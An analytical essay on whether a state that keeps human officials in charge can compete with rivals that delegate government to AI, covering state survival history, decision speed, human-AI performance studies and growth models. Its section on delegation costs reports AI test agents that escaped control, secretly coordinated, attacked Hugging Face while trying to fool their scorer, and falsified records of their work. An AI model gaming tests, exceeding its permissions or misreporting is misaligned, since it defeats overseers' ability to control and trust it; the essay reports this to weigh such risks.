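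From the 1860s, the Qing dynasty in China built arsenals, shipyards and a modern navy but mostly kept its old way of making decisions, leaving the court, the examinations that selected officials and the fragmented provincial finances largely unchanged. In the war of 1894–95, Japan destroyed China's northern fleet, which fought with little help from the country's other fleets. The court attempted much broader reforms in 1898 but abandoned most of them within about a hundred days. It took many of them up again after 1901, and the dynasty fell in 1912. China survived as a state, though foreign powers had taken ports and special privileges.

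The Qing approach looks like that of a holdout state that uses AI in every ministry but leaves decisions to officials. The resemblance counts against the holdout only if human decision-making is its weak point, as the court's decision-making was for the Qing. Japan's improved government was also run by human ministers, so its victory is evidence for reorganising how people make decisions, but not for or against replacing them.

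### How often states die

Counts are useful here because individual cases can support almost any conclusion. In *State Death*, Fazal followed states over two centuries and found that half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

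If there were about 65 states at a time and one died every three years, each faced a risk of roughly 0.5 per cent a year. So even before 1945, an average state had about a 78 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, although states in bad locations had much worse odds.

States' survival has depended heavily on their location. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis to compare how long states survived, controlling for power and alliances. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength from it, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. One or both may therefore invade, even if both would have been content with an independent state between them. A human-governed state between two rivals that delegate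 decisions to AI could be in danger for the same reason, even if neither rival objected to its human government.

She also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for a holdout, since it suggests that a state can fall behind and still survive. But weakness is safest in a remote place that nobody wants, like the Andaman Islands, and a rich country full of chip factories can't count on being left alone.

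Diplomatic recognition seems to have helped states survive here, as it had at Westphalia. Fazal reports that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. In India, Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and invasion often followed such arrangements.

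About half of the states that died violently after 1816 were later restored, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of restoration. But Fazal's data record whether a state controls its foreign policy, and a state that keeps humans governing also has to preserve its form of government. The data don't count Japan as a state death in 1868, when the Meiji Restoration replaced the shogunate, and they wouldn't count a state whose cabinet handed every decision to an AI system.

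### Is the norm against conquest weakening?

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a *norm against conquest*, a shared rule that states may not take one another's territory by force. The United Nations Charter contains it, and the United States did much to enforce it. The norm has let some states survive despite being badly governed and very uncompetitive. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to defend the country's borders.

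The size of the change after 1945 is in some dispute. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) argues that European international law already meaningfully limited conquest in the nineteenth century. The causes are also uncertain. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025) separates technological and economic explanations from political ones. Land may have become less valuable as a source of wealth and power, while war became more expensive and trade gave access to foreign resources without conquest. Or peace between neighbours may have depended on the norm against conquest, American leadership, open trade and the spread of democracy, all of which are now under strain.

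Schultz expects the economic restraints to persist unless the sources of growth and military power change dramatically. Advanced AI could be such a change, for example if it made land for energy and data centres more valuable or made occupation cheaper. In that case, a holdout could not safely rely on either set of restraints.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the largest challenge in decades to the norm against conquest, because Russia tried to take over an entire recognised state. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, argues that the norm is eroding, and that small seizures of territory may damage it more than large ones because they provoke less resistance. Other states reacted weakly when Russia took Crimea in 2014, and hardly at all when Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. She thinks the norm still has some force, since governments that break it usually claim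 that it doesn't apply to their case.

The United States has become less reliable in defending the ban on annexation. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments with historically maintaining the ban, and lists President Trump's threats among the dangers to it. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 without a UN mandate, according to Fair Observer's *Donald Trump’s Quest for Greenland and the Future of Multilateralism* (2026). Trump then announced that the United States would run the country.

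Trump also wanted Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. At Davos that January he ruled out taking it by force, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*. By September the two governments had a deal. Chatham House's *Denmark’s Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with rallying international support, moving the dispute out of public view and addressing the American interests behind the public demand. This is some evidence that a small state can still resist a much stronger one, but weaker evidence about resisting a rival, because Denmark and the United States are allies.

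Legal enforcement is limited if a great power seizes territory by force. In WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* (2026), the law professor MJ Durkee notes that the United States could veto binding action against itself in the UN Security Council. Other states would still have a duty not to recognise the seizure, and could respond with economic or diplomatic measures.

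Schultz doubts that border disputes will break out everywhere. He estimates that 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their latest one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 per cent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military threats or force in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare after twenty years of peace. A state that kept humans governing would therefore start out fairly safe if its borders were long settled, but not if a delegating neighbour already claimed it, as China claims Taiwan.

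Even a strong norm against taking territory would not protect a state's government. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government without claiming any land, and the American-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq also replaced governments but left the borders in place. A delegating state could do the same to a holdout whose government it disliked, which might remove the holdout's human officials while leaving its territory intact.

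### Do slow governments lose wars?

*Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) found that democracies had won about 80 per cent of their wars since 1815, and 93 per cent of those they started, compared with about 60 per cent for dictatorships that started wars. Critics had thought for centuries that democracies were bad at war because parliaments, free newspapers and elections all take time. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies win mainly because leaders who can lose an election avoid wars they expect to lose, and because soldiers from democratic societies fight with more initiative. If the first reason is right, the debate that slows a democracy down also stops some bad decisions.

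In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) replied that a state's type of government hardly affects whether it wins wars. Many of the wars in such datasets were mismatches that the stronger side would have won under any type of government, and others were won by coalitions that included dictatorships. Democracies also tend to be rich, which helps them win and may help them stay democratic.

Downes (2009) challenged the statistics more directly in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw, and had grouped states that joined a war in progress with those that were attacked. When Downes included draws and treated the joiners separately, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. He also examined President Johnson's decision to escalate in Vietnam in 1965, when answering to voters pushed Johnson towards a bad war. Johnson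 knew the prospects were poor, but he feared that losing Vietnam would cost him support for his domestic programme.

These papers disagree about whether democracy helps states win wars or makes no difference, but none finds that democracies lose more often. That is useful to a holdout, because it means open argument and divided authority haven't been a general handicap in war. How well this carries over to a war against a state that delegates decisions to AI depends on when the delays happen. Months of debate before a war are worthwhile if they prevent a disaster, but if a general needs a minister's approval while missiles are in the air, it may come too late.

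### Where the analogy breaks down

Humans governed all of these rival states. Polish deputies and Prussian officials read, argued and calculated at about the same speed, so the gap between their governments came from organisation, and people could close it by reorganising. AI systems governing a rival state might think more and faster than human officials, and a state still governed by humans couldn't close that gap with a reform such as abolishing a veto. If the lead were very large, the colonial conquests of Africa and Asia would be a better comparison than the rivalries of European monarchies, and far fewer states survived those conquests.

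The changes were also slow. Japan had fifteen years between the arrival of the American ships and its revolution, and another 26 before it fought China. The Hansa declined over several generations. AI systems have improved noticeably from year to year, so a holdout that discovered it was losing might have only a few budget cycles to respond.

The occupiers in Fazal's data needed large numbers of soldiers and clerks, and many left as resistance made occupation harder to sustain. If a delegating state could watch and police a conquered population mostly with machines, fewer states might regain independence. But nuclear weapons, which no state had for most of the period she studied, could make conquest too dangerous to attempt.

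States that copied a rival in the past also had more evidence. When Italian rulers looked to the monarchies of Prussia and Russia as models, they could see how well those monarchies had fought wars and collected taxes over many years. A government that delegates its decisions to AI in the next few years will have no such record, and some states that delegate may fail before any that don't.

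## What does a state lose by keeping human decision-makers?

A government that keeps people in charge could make decisions more slowly than a delegating rival, make worse ones, or make too few. One of these losses can occur without the others. An official who spends a week on a tax ruling may get it right, while a department can decide thousands of cases quickly and badly. The fairest way to measure the losses is to compare the delegating rival with a state that uses AI for everything except the decision itself.

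### Speed

Suppose a decision takes a ministry 100 hours of work. Officials spend 90 of them collecting facts, estimating costs and drafting, and 10 weighing the options and choosing one. An AI system can do any of this work 50 times faster. If a state keeps the 10 hours of judgment for its officials and gives the rest to the AI, which does it in 1.8 hours, the decision takes 11.8 hours. A rival that delegates everything finishes in 2 hours.

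The holdout is now more than eight times faster than it used to be, but it takes 5.9 times as long as its rival. The numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If officials keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the holdout takes

*R* = *hs* + (1 − *h*)

times as long as the rival. If AI becomes 500 times faster than people, the rival needs 12 minutes and the holdout still needs just over 10 hours, which makes *R* about 51. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The part of a job that nobody can speed up sets a minimum for the whole.

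The holdout could shorten the deliberation instead. If its officials spent 1 hour on judgment and gave AI the other 99 hours of work, the decision would take about 3 hours, only about 50% longer than the rival's. But an hour may not be enough for officials to understand what they are signing, and a state that kept cutting this time could lose effective control without ever deciding to give it up. The option is still tempting because it requires no change in the law and officials still sign everything.

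For many decisions the gap hardly matters, because most of the time is spent waiting. A 30-day public consultation adds 720 hours for both states, so the holdout takes 731.8 hours and the rival 722, a difference of about 1 per cent. A parliament that votes on the budget once a year gains nothing from having the draft ten hours earlier. Many countries deliberately slow constitutional change by requiring a second vote or a referendum, which gives opponents time to organise and supporters time to change their minds.

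Speed matters most when an opponent sets the pace, as in cyber defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI programs to search constantly for weaknesses, adapt to defences and attack many targets at once. If an attacker changed its method every two hours, a defender who needed 11.8 hours for each decision would always be responding to a method the attacker had already abandoned. Faster decisions wouldn't fix every weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws, because operators can't interrupt the service or the developer has gone out of business.

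A state that keeps human decision-makers can make some decisions in advance. Officials could authorise a system to disconnect a suspicious server for an hour, then review the case and reconnect the server if the system was wrong. This wouldn't count as delegating the decision to AI, since people set the limits and can reverse the result. Advance authorisation works less well where even a short interruption does serious harm, such as in a hospital, and even less well for decisions about incoming missiles.

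A finance ministry doesn't need to act as fast as investment firms trade. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper about companies, notes that these firms already use AI to trade in microseconds, for profits of a fraction of a cent per trade. The ministry needs to decide whether to rescue a bank before the bank runs out of money, which usually leaves hours or days. Governments can also slow a market down, for example by requiring the exchange to suspend trading when prices fall too far.

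A state that keeps human decision-makers could also lose treaty partners because it replies slowly. Over ten rounds of negotiation, its replies alone would take 118 hours of work, compared with 20 for a state that delegates to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to delegate to spread well beyond such cases. So do Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that every gain in speed will require more AI to keep up. But their argument is about business, where a competitor can usually act without waiting for anyone, so it applies better to export promotion than to pensions.

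### Quality

In experiments, people often make results worse than an AI system would have achieved alone, so a state that waits for its officials to decide may not get a better decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed a task separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as officials would in a state that kept human decision-makers.

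The differences below are given as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27). When people produced open-ended work, such as text or images, the combinations seemed to gain (0.19), although this could be chance because there were only 34 results. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Combinations gained when people did (0.46) and lost when the AI did (−0.54).

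Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, and that those who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

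If they are right, officials add most in areas where they already outperform AI, and progress in AI keeps reducing the number of those areas. A state that keeps human decision-makers might start with officials who outperform AI, like the bird-watchers, and later find that AI outperforms the same officials, as it did the people guessing at hotel reviews.

The newest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. It used an almost entirely different set of studies and found similar results.

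| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

The loss looks larger in the 2026 analysis than in the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve less trust than those from 2024. Both analyses found a loss, and their agreement is more persuasive than either number.

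The 2026 analysis also found that AI alone clearly beat people alone on decision tasks, but the two did about equally well on tasks that involved creating something. A holdout wants to keep the decisions and is willing to delegate the drafting, so it would be keeping people on the kind of task where they did worse than AI.

Giving people and AI different parts of a task may help. Combinations that divided the work this way did better in the 2026 analysis. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show anything. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. For a holdout, the finding suggests that officials shouldn't spend their time second-guessing forecasts. An AI system could estimate how many families each version of a housing benefit would reach, and officials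 could decide which families should come first.

The experiments also used tasks that could be scored, such as identifying fake hotel reviews, but a division of money between housing and disability has no correct answer until somebody decides what the money is for. Even if an AI system predicted the effects of each division better than any economist, people would still disagree about which effects they want. The experiments don't show how years of working with AI affect people's skills either. Many used online crowdworkers, who gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis, so experienced officials might do better.

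*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An *aligned* AI system, one that reliably pursues what people want, could do better on every count and might even increase people's control over what happens to them. But this is control over results rather than effective control by officials. Citizens might reasonably accept somewhat worse budgets if they can vote out whoever writes them, but they would find it much harder to accept thousands of deaths in an epidemic that an AI system would have contained.

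### Scale

Officials also have limited time. A department of 1,000 people who each work 1,600 hours a year could make 16,000 decisions a year if each took 100 hours. If AI did all but the last 10 hours of work on each decision, the same people could make 160,000. A rival state that delegated its decisions to AI could make as many as its computers could handle. If it made 10 million a year, a state that kept human decision-makers would need 62,500 officials to match it, even if each spent only 10 hours per decision.

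A state that keeps human decision-makers probably shouldn't hire enough officials to match the number of decisions a rival makes with AI. Governments already handle large numbers of cases by making one decision that covers many of them, as a parliament does when it sets a pension formula. The state could have its officials write the rules and let software apply them, but it would give up tailoring decisions to individual cases. The rival could set a separate inspection schedule for every restaurant, or a separate repayment plan for every small company that owed tax.

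Some of that tailoring would be valuable, but each additional decision adds less. Once the 1,000 riskiest restaurants have their own schedules, a schedule for the 50,000th adds little. People may also prefer a general rule to a decision made just for them, because they can read the rule and compare their treatment with their neighbours'. A holdout would therefore probably lose less than one would expect from the number of decisions alone, at least until the delegating state found new uses for millions of decisions.

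### Could officials copy a rival's strategies?

A state that keeps human decision-makers might keep up with its rivals by doing whatever they do, in proportion to its resources. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, states a general version of this idea: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. This influence is flexible, like money, so its owner can decide later how to use it.

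If this is true, a group that starts with 5 per cent of the world's resources can expect to keep about 5 per cent, whatever it values, by investing, arming and bargaining as its competitors do. Christiano used it as a premise for other arguments and didn't claim to have proved it, and he was writing about people competing with AI systems rather than about states. If it also holds for states, those that keep human decision-makers wouldn't have to shrink relative to their rivals as long as they copied their investments and technology, and there would be little selection against them.

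Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail. AI systems may care more about the distant future than people do, and so save and invest more. He thought this would give them a one-time advantage without changing the basic pattern. In the discussion under his post, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A state could do the same by buying a system that pursued the wrong aims, and it would then lose influence without any rival defeating it.

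Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, objected that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. He also argued that a system that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that corrects for them, especially if rivals are ready to exploit those mistakes. This second objection applies fully to a holdout, which lets officials overrule the system as a matter of principle, even when they are wrong.

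Christiano replied that the user's instructions could be very broad, for example "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would work out the strategy, and the user would keep whatever it gained. He described a user who "can't even tell whether they are in control of the situation". A government in that position would be a delegating state, even if it became rich and secure and its AI faithfully served its citizens.

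Strategy-stealing is therefore better at protecting what people want than at keeping them in government. A state that keeps human decision-makers can copy a rival's factories, alliances and forecasts, but not its practice of acting before anyone has understood the decision. It will fall behind wherever the rival's lead comes from that practice.

### What delegation can cost

A delegating state gains from this speed only if its AI systems do what it wants. The best-documented reason to doubt that they would is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

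OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills, intending each to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that couldn't complete their tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to send each other messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including agents that noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

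METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to get information about the software that would score their work. They were apparently not trying to steal anything. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had also made small falsifications in the record of what they did.

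The test setting was unusual, since a finance ministry wouldn't ask its agents to break into anything. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched also took no part. But governments often set impossible tasks, such as telling an agency to halve its waiting times without spending more. An agent that responded by changing how the agency recorded waiting times would be behaving similarly to the agents in the test. Human managers have done this too, though they can't recruit 700 colleagues to help over a weekend.

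The incident also shows how hard it is for people to supervise agents at this scale. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take nearly 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. METR's investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR stated that OpenAI hadn't removed anything important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

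The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents make it unlikely that the July attack was an isolated event, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the tasks agents completed without such trouble.

Errors are more dangerous if they happen together. Imagine a government with 20 ministries, each of which uses an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the systems are different and fail independently, the chance that five or more ministries fail in the same year is about one in 730,000. If all 20 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases. But a government can usually cope with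 one failed ministry by drawing on the staff and money of the others, and it can't do that when they have all failed.

Something like this happened among the agents in July. They had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and the attack grew out of this work. Having more agents didn't correct the mistake because they shared it.

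Even in a state that keeps human decision-makers, officials can all make the same mistakes if they take advice from one model. Officials who went to the same universities also tend to make the same mistakes. Human decision-makers help only if some of them know enough to disagree with the model and have a reason to do so.

Delegation could also make a government stop trying new things. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every company lets an AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent learns only from the strategies it has tried. Over time its predictions about those become almost perfect, so it stops trying others, even if an untested strategy in its catalogue is better. The companies can make good profits for a long time, but new strategies become rare. A manager can restart the search by adding a new option, although the model also implies that managers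 won't do this while profits are high.

In government, an AI system that had always paid housing benefit to landlords might predict the results of that policy very accurately and never find out that paying tenants worked better. An official or an election could force it to try paying tenants. The model assumes, but doesn't show, that people can come up with options that AI can't. It also applies to organisations run entirely by people, who get stuck in the same way.

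A state might accept these risks if it could return decisions to humans after a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to become harder over time, as the economy comes to depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, an organisation would need to have kept its expertise, institutional knowledge and arrangements for deliberation. Paying to keep these would reduce a delegating state's savings, but without them the state would be relying on its systems never to fail badly.

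### How reliable would AI have to be?

The holdout loses something by waiting and gains something if its officials prevent mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of an hour's delay and *L* the cost of a serious error. Let *a* be the error rate of AI acting alone and *b* the error rate of officials who use AI. The holdout in the earlier example takes 9.8 hours longer than its rival, so delegation comes out ahead if

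9.8*c* > (*a* − *b*) × *L*

The break-even point, 9.8*c*/*L*, is how many more errors AI alone can make before delegation stops being worthwhile. The costs below are invented.

| Decision | Cost of an hour's delay | Cost of a serious error | Extra errors at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a server under attack | €50,000 | €1 million | 49 in 100 |
| Granting a building permit | €50 | €500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
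| Redividing a benefits budget | €1,000 | €100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

An AI system that defends servers can be much less accurate than officials and still be the better choice, because delay does so much damage. For decisions about the benefits budget, though, one extra error per 10,000 cancels the whole gain from speed.

If AI alone makes fewer errors than officials who use AI, *a* − *b* is negative and the state that delegates does better in every row. This happened with the fake hotel reviews, where involving people added 4 errors per 100. In the bird test, involving people removed 17 errors per 100, and a holdout with officials that good would be ahead on permits and budgets, but not on servers. The holdout's disadvantage is therefore largest for fast decisions that AI makes well. It shrinks as delay costs less, and becomes an advantage where officials catch even a few expensive mistakes.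 If the mistakes are likely to happen in every ministry at once, *L* is higher and officials need to catch even fewer to justify their salaries.

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for important government decisions, and they may be impossible to measure for rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 decisions, a ministry would have to watch it make about 30,000 in a row without such an error. If the ministry redivides its budget every month, that would take 2,500 years. The ministry would have to rely on simulated decisions and trust that the system behaves the same way when the decisions are real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and they spent much of it looking for ways to fool the scorer.

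## Could a holdout keep up economically?

A country's factories, banks and laboratories can run on AI while people still decide its taxes, laws and budget. Slow public decisions then reduce growth only where companies must wait for the government, for example for a building permit or a power grid connection. A holdout that automates production as fast as its rivals might therefore lose only a little growth each year. If it also kept AI out of its companies, it could lose most of the growth that AI makes possible.

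The difference between these policies becomes very large over time. Suppose a holdout and a delegating state start with economies of equal size and grow at the following invented rates.

| Delegating state's growth | Holdout's growth | Years | Delegating state's economy as a multiple of the holdout's | How far behind the holdout is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 20 | 1.2 | 2 years |
| 10% | 3% | 20 | 3.7 | 14 years |
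| 30% | 3% | 10 | 10 | 9 years |

A holdout might grow by 9 per cent a year if it automated its economy and only its slower public decisions held back growth. After 20 years it would be more than five times as rich as when it started, and about as rich as its rival had been two years earlier. A state that avoided AI altogether could expect growth closer to 3 per cent.

A fixed delay does less harm than a lower growth rate. If every new technology arrives six months late because officials have to approve it, but both economies grow by 10 per cent a year, the rival's economy stays 5 per cent larger. At 30 per cent growth, the same delay would put the rival 14 per cent ahead. The holdout keeps falling further behind only if the delay keeps growing, as it would if permit applications doubled every few years and the number of officials stayed the same.

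### Could an economy grow by 30 per cent a year?

Economic growth is normally limited because economies can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. That limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, including making more machines. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work and concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research as well would make growth rise sooner, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause the rise.

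The growth rate would depend on how much the machines produce. If they don't improve, a fully automated economy grows each year by

share of output invested × output per euro of machinery − share of machinery that wears out

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year. Each euro of capital produces €0.40 a year. The growth rate is the share of output invested times the output per euro of capital, minus the rate of wear, which gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Growth of 30 per cent would require each euro of capital to produce more than four times as much, or a much higher rate of investment.

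Research could produce such machines if AI also did the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the combined effect of these loops is stronger than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was enough to produce runaway growth within six years.

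That result depends on how well extra researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That assumption is implausible if some experiments have to wait for the results of others. According to the article, automated research should still produce a technological explosion, though probably later.

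Jones and Tonetti get slower growth because they treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that a shortage of one task limits output however much there is of the others. If machines take over tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and do them with unlimited productivity, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means not very easily. Automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would then raise output by less than a fifth.

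Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over the coming decades, though they call their numbers preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite, so the model must become inaccurate before then. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because its author, Bayesian Investor, expects automation sooner than Jones does.

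Most economists expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14 per cent chance to very rapid progress by 2030, with AI that could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7. They cited the time needed to build power stations and data centres, chip shortages, slow adoption by businesses and an ageing population. AI experts in the same survey expected 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

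The economists estimate that rapid progress would make the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. A holdout that missed all this extra growth would still have an economy four-fifths the size of an otherwise identical rival's. A rich country could tolerate that loss, which is smaller than many existing gaps between neighbours. A holdout needs to worry about being outgrown mainly if the models with explosive growth are right.

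### Would officials hold the economy back?

If officials' decisions are a weak link, they will limit a holdout's growth even if it automates its factories. Suppose public decisions account for 1 per cent of an economy's costs, and machines do the other 99 per cent with unlimited productivity. With *σ* at 0.3, output levels off at about seven times its starting level. A rival that automated the last 1 per cent would have no such ceiling. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who check AI's work, and concludes that 1 per cent of essential human oversight is enough to prevent runaway growth.

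This calculation probably exaggerates the danger to a holdout. It assumes that each additional factory needs additional official work, although one general rule can cover any number of factories. It also keeps the amount of human work fixed. If ten times as many people did the official work, the ceiling would be ten times higher. An automated economy would have plenty of people to spare, though training them would take longer than hiring them.

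An economy in which some tasks always need people may also take a long time to fall behind. Jones and Tonetti compared an economy in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people with one that eventually automates everything. If machines keep improving as they have historically, the two would be indistinguishable for 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as computers, they would diverge by about 2060. A holdout could monitor which pattern its own economy was following and adjust its permit system accordingly, without handing the budget or the courts to AI.

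### Could one state leave the rest behind?

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one keeps its lead but doesn't extend it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because output can buy more AI workers. It uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

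where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets the pace. Take *k* as 0.05. An economy of size 1 then grows by about 5 per cent in its first year, and an economy of size 1.2 by about 6. After ten years their sizes are 2 and 3, and after fifteen years they are 4 and 12. The larger economy's lead has gone from 20 per cent to threefold although both followed the same equation.

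Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level. It attributes to Britain an eightfold increase in its share relative to other countries during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

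The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought doubts that it could. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside any one country. American AI companies would make a lot of money by instructing German workers in how to build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought expects such an effort mainly from a bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or from a small group that had seized power.

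A holdout should therefore care more about which bloc it belongs to than about its own growth rate. A bloc of delegating states might refuse to admit the holdout, but the bloc's smaller members would have a reason to object, because they could be excluded next. If 51 equal members can exclude 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25.

If technology eventually reaches its limits, the leader's growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Forethought warns that the leader might prevent this by taking resources in space while still ahead. The Earth receives about a billionth of the sun's energy, so a state that controlled most of the rest could keep its lead permanently. A holdout that hopes to wait out a period of fast growth would need a share of those resources, or a treaty reserving one for it.

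### Would capital and companies leave?

Investors look for the highest return after tax, allowing for risk. A company that would have to wait a year for permission to build a data centre in the holdout may build it in a delegating state instead, and suppliers and engineers may follow. The holdout would then lose later investment as well as the data centre.

Poor relations between states can reduce the flow of capital in either direction. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models AI capital as something countries trade, and in the model cross-border investment becomes more expensive as countries grow apart politically. A holdout on bad terms with delegating states would probably lose less capital to them, but it would also find it harder to attract theirs.

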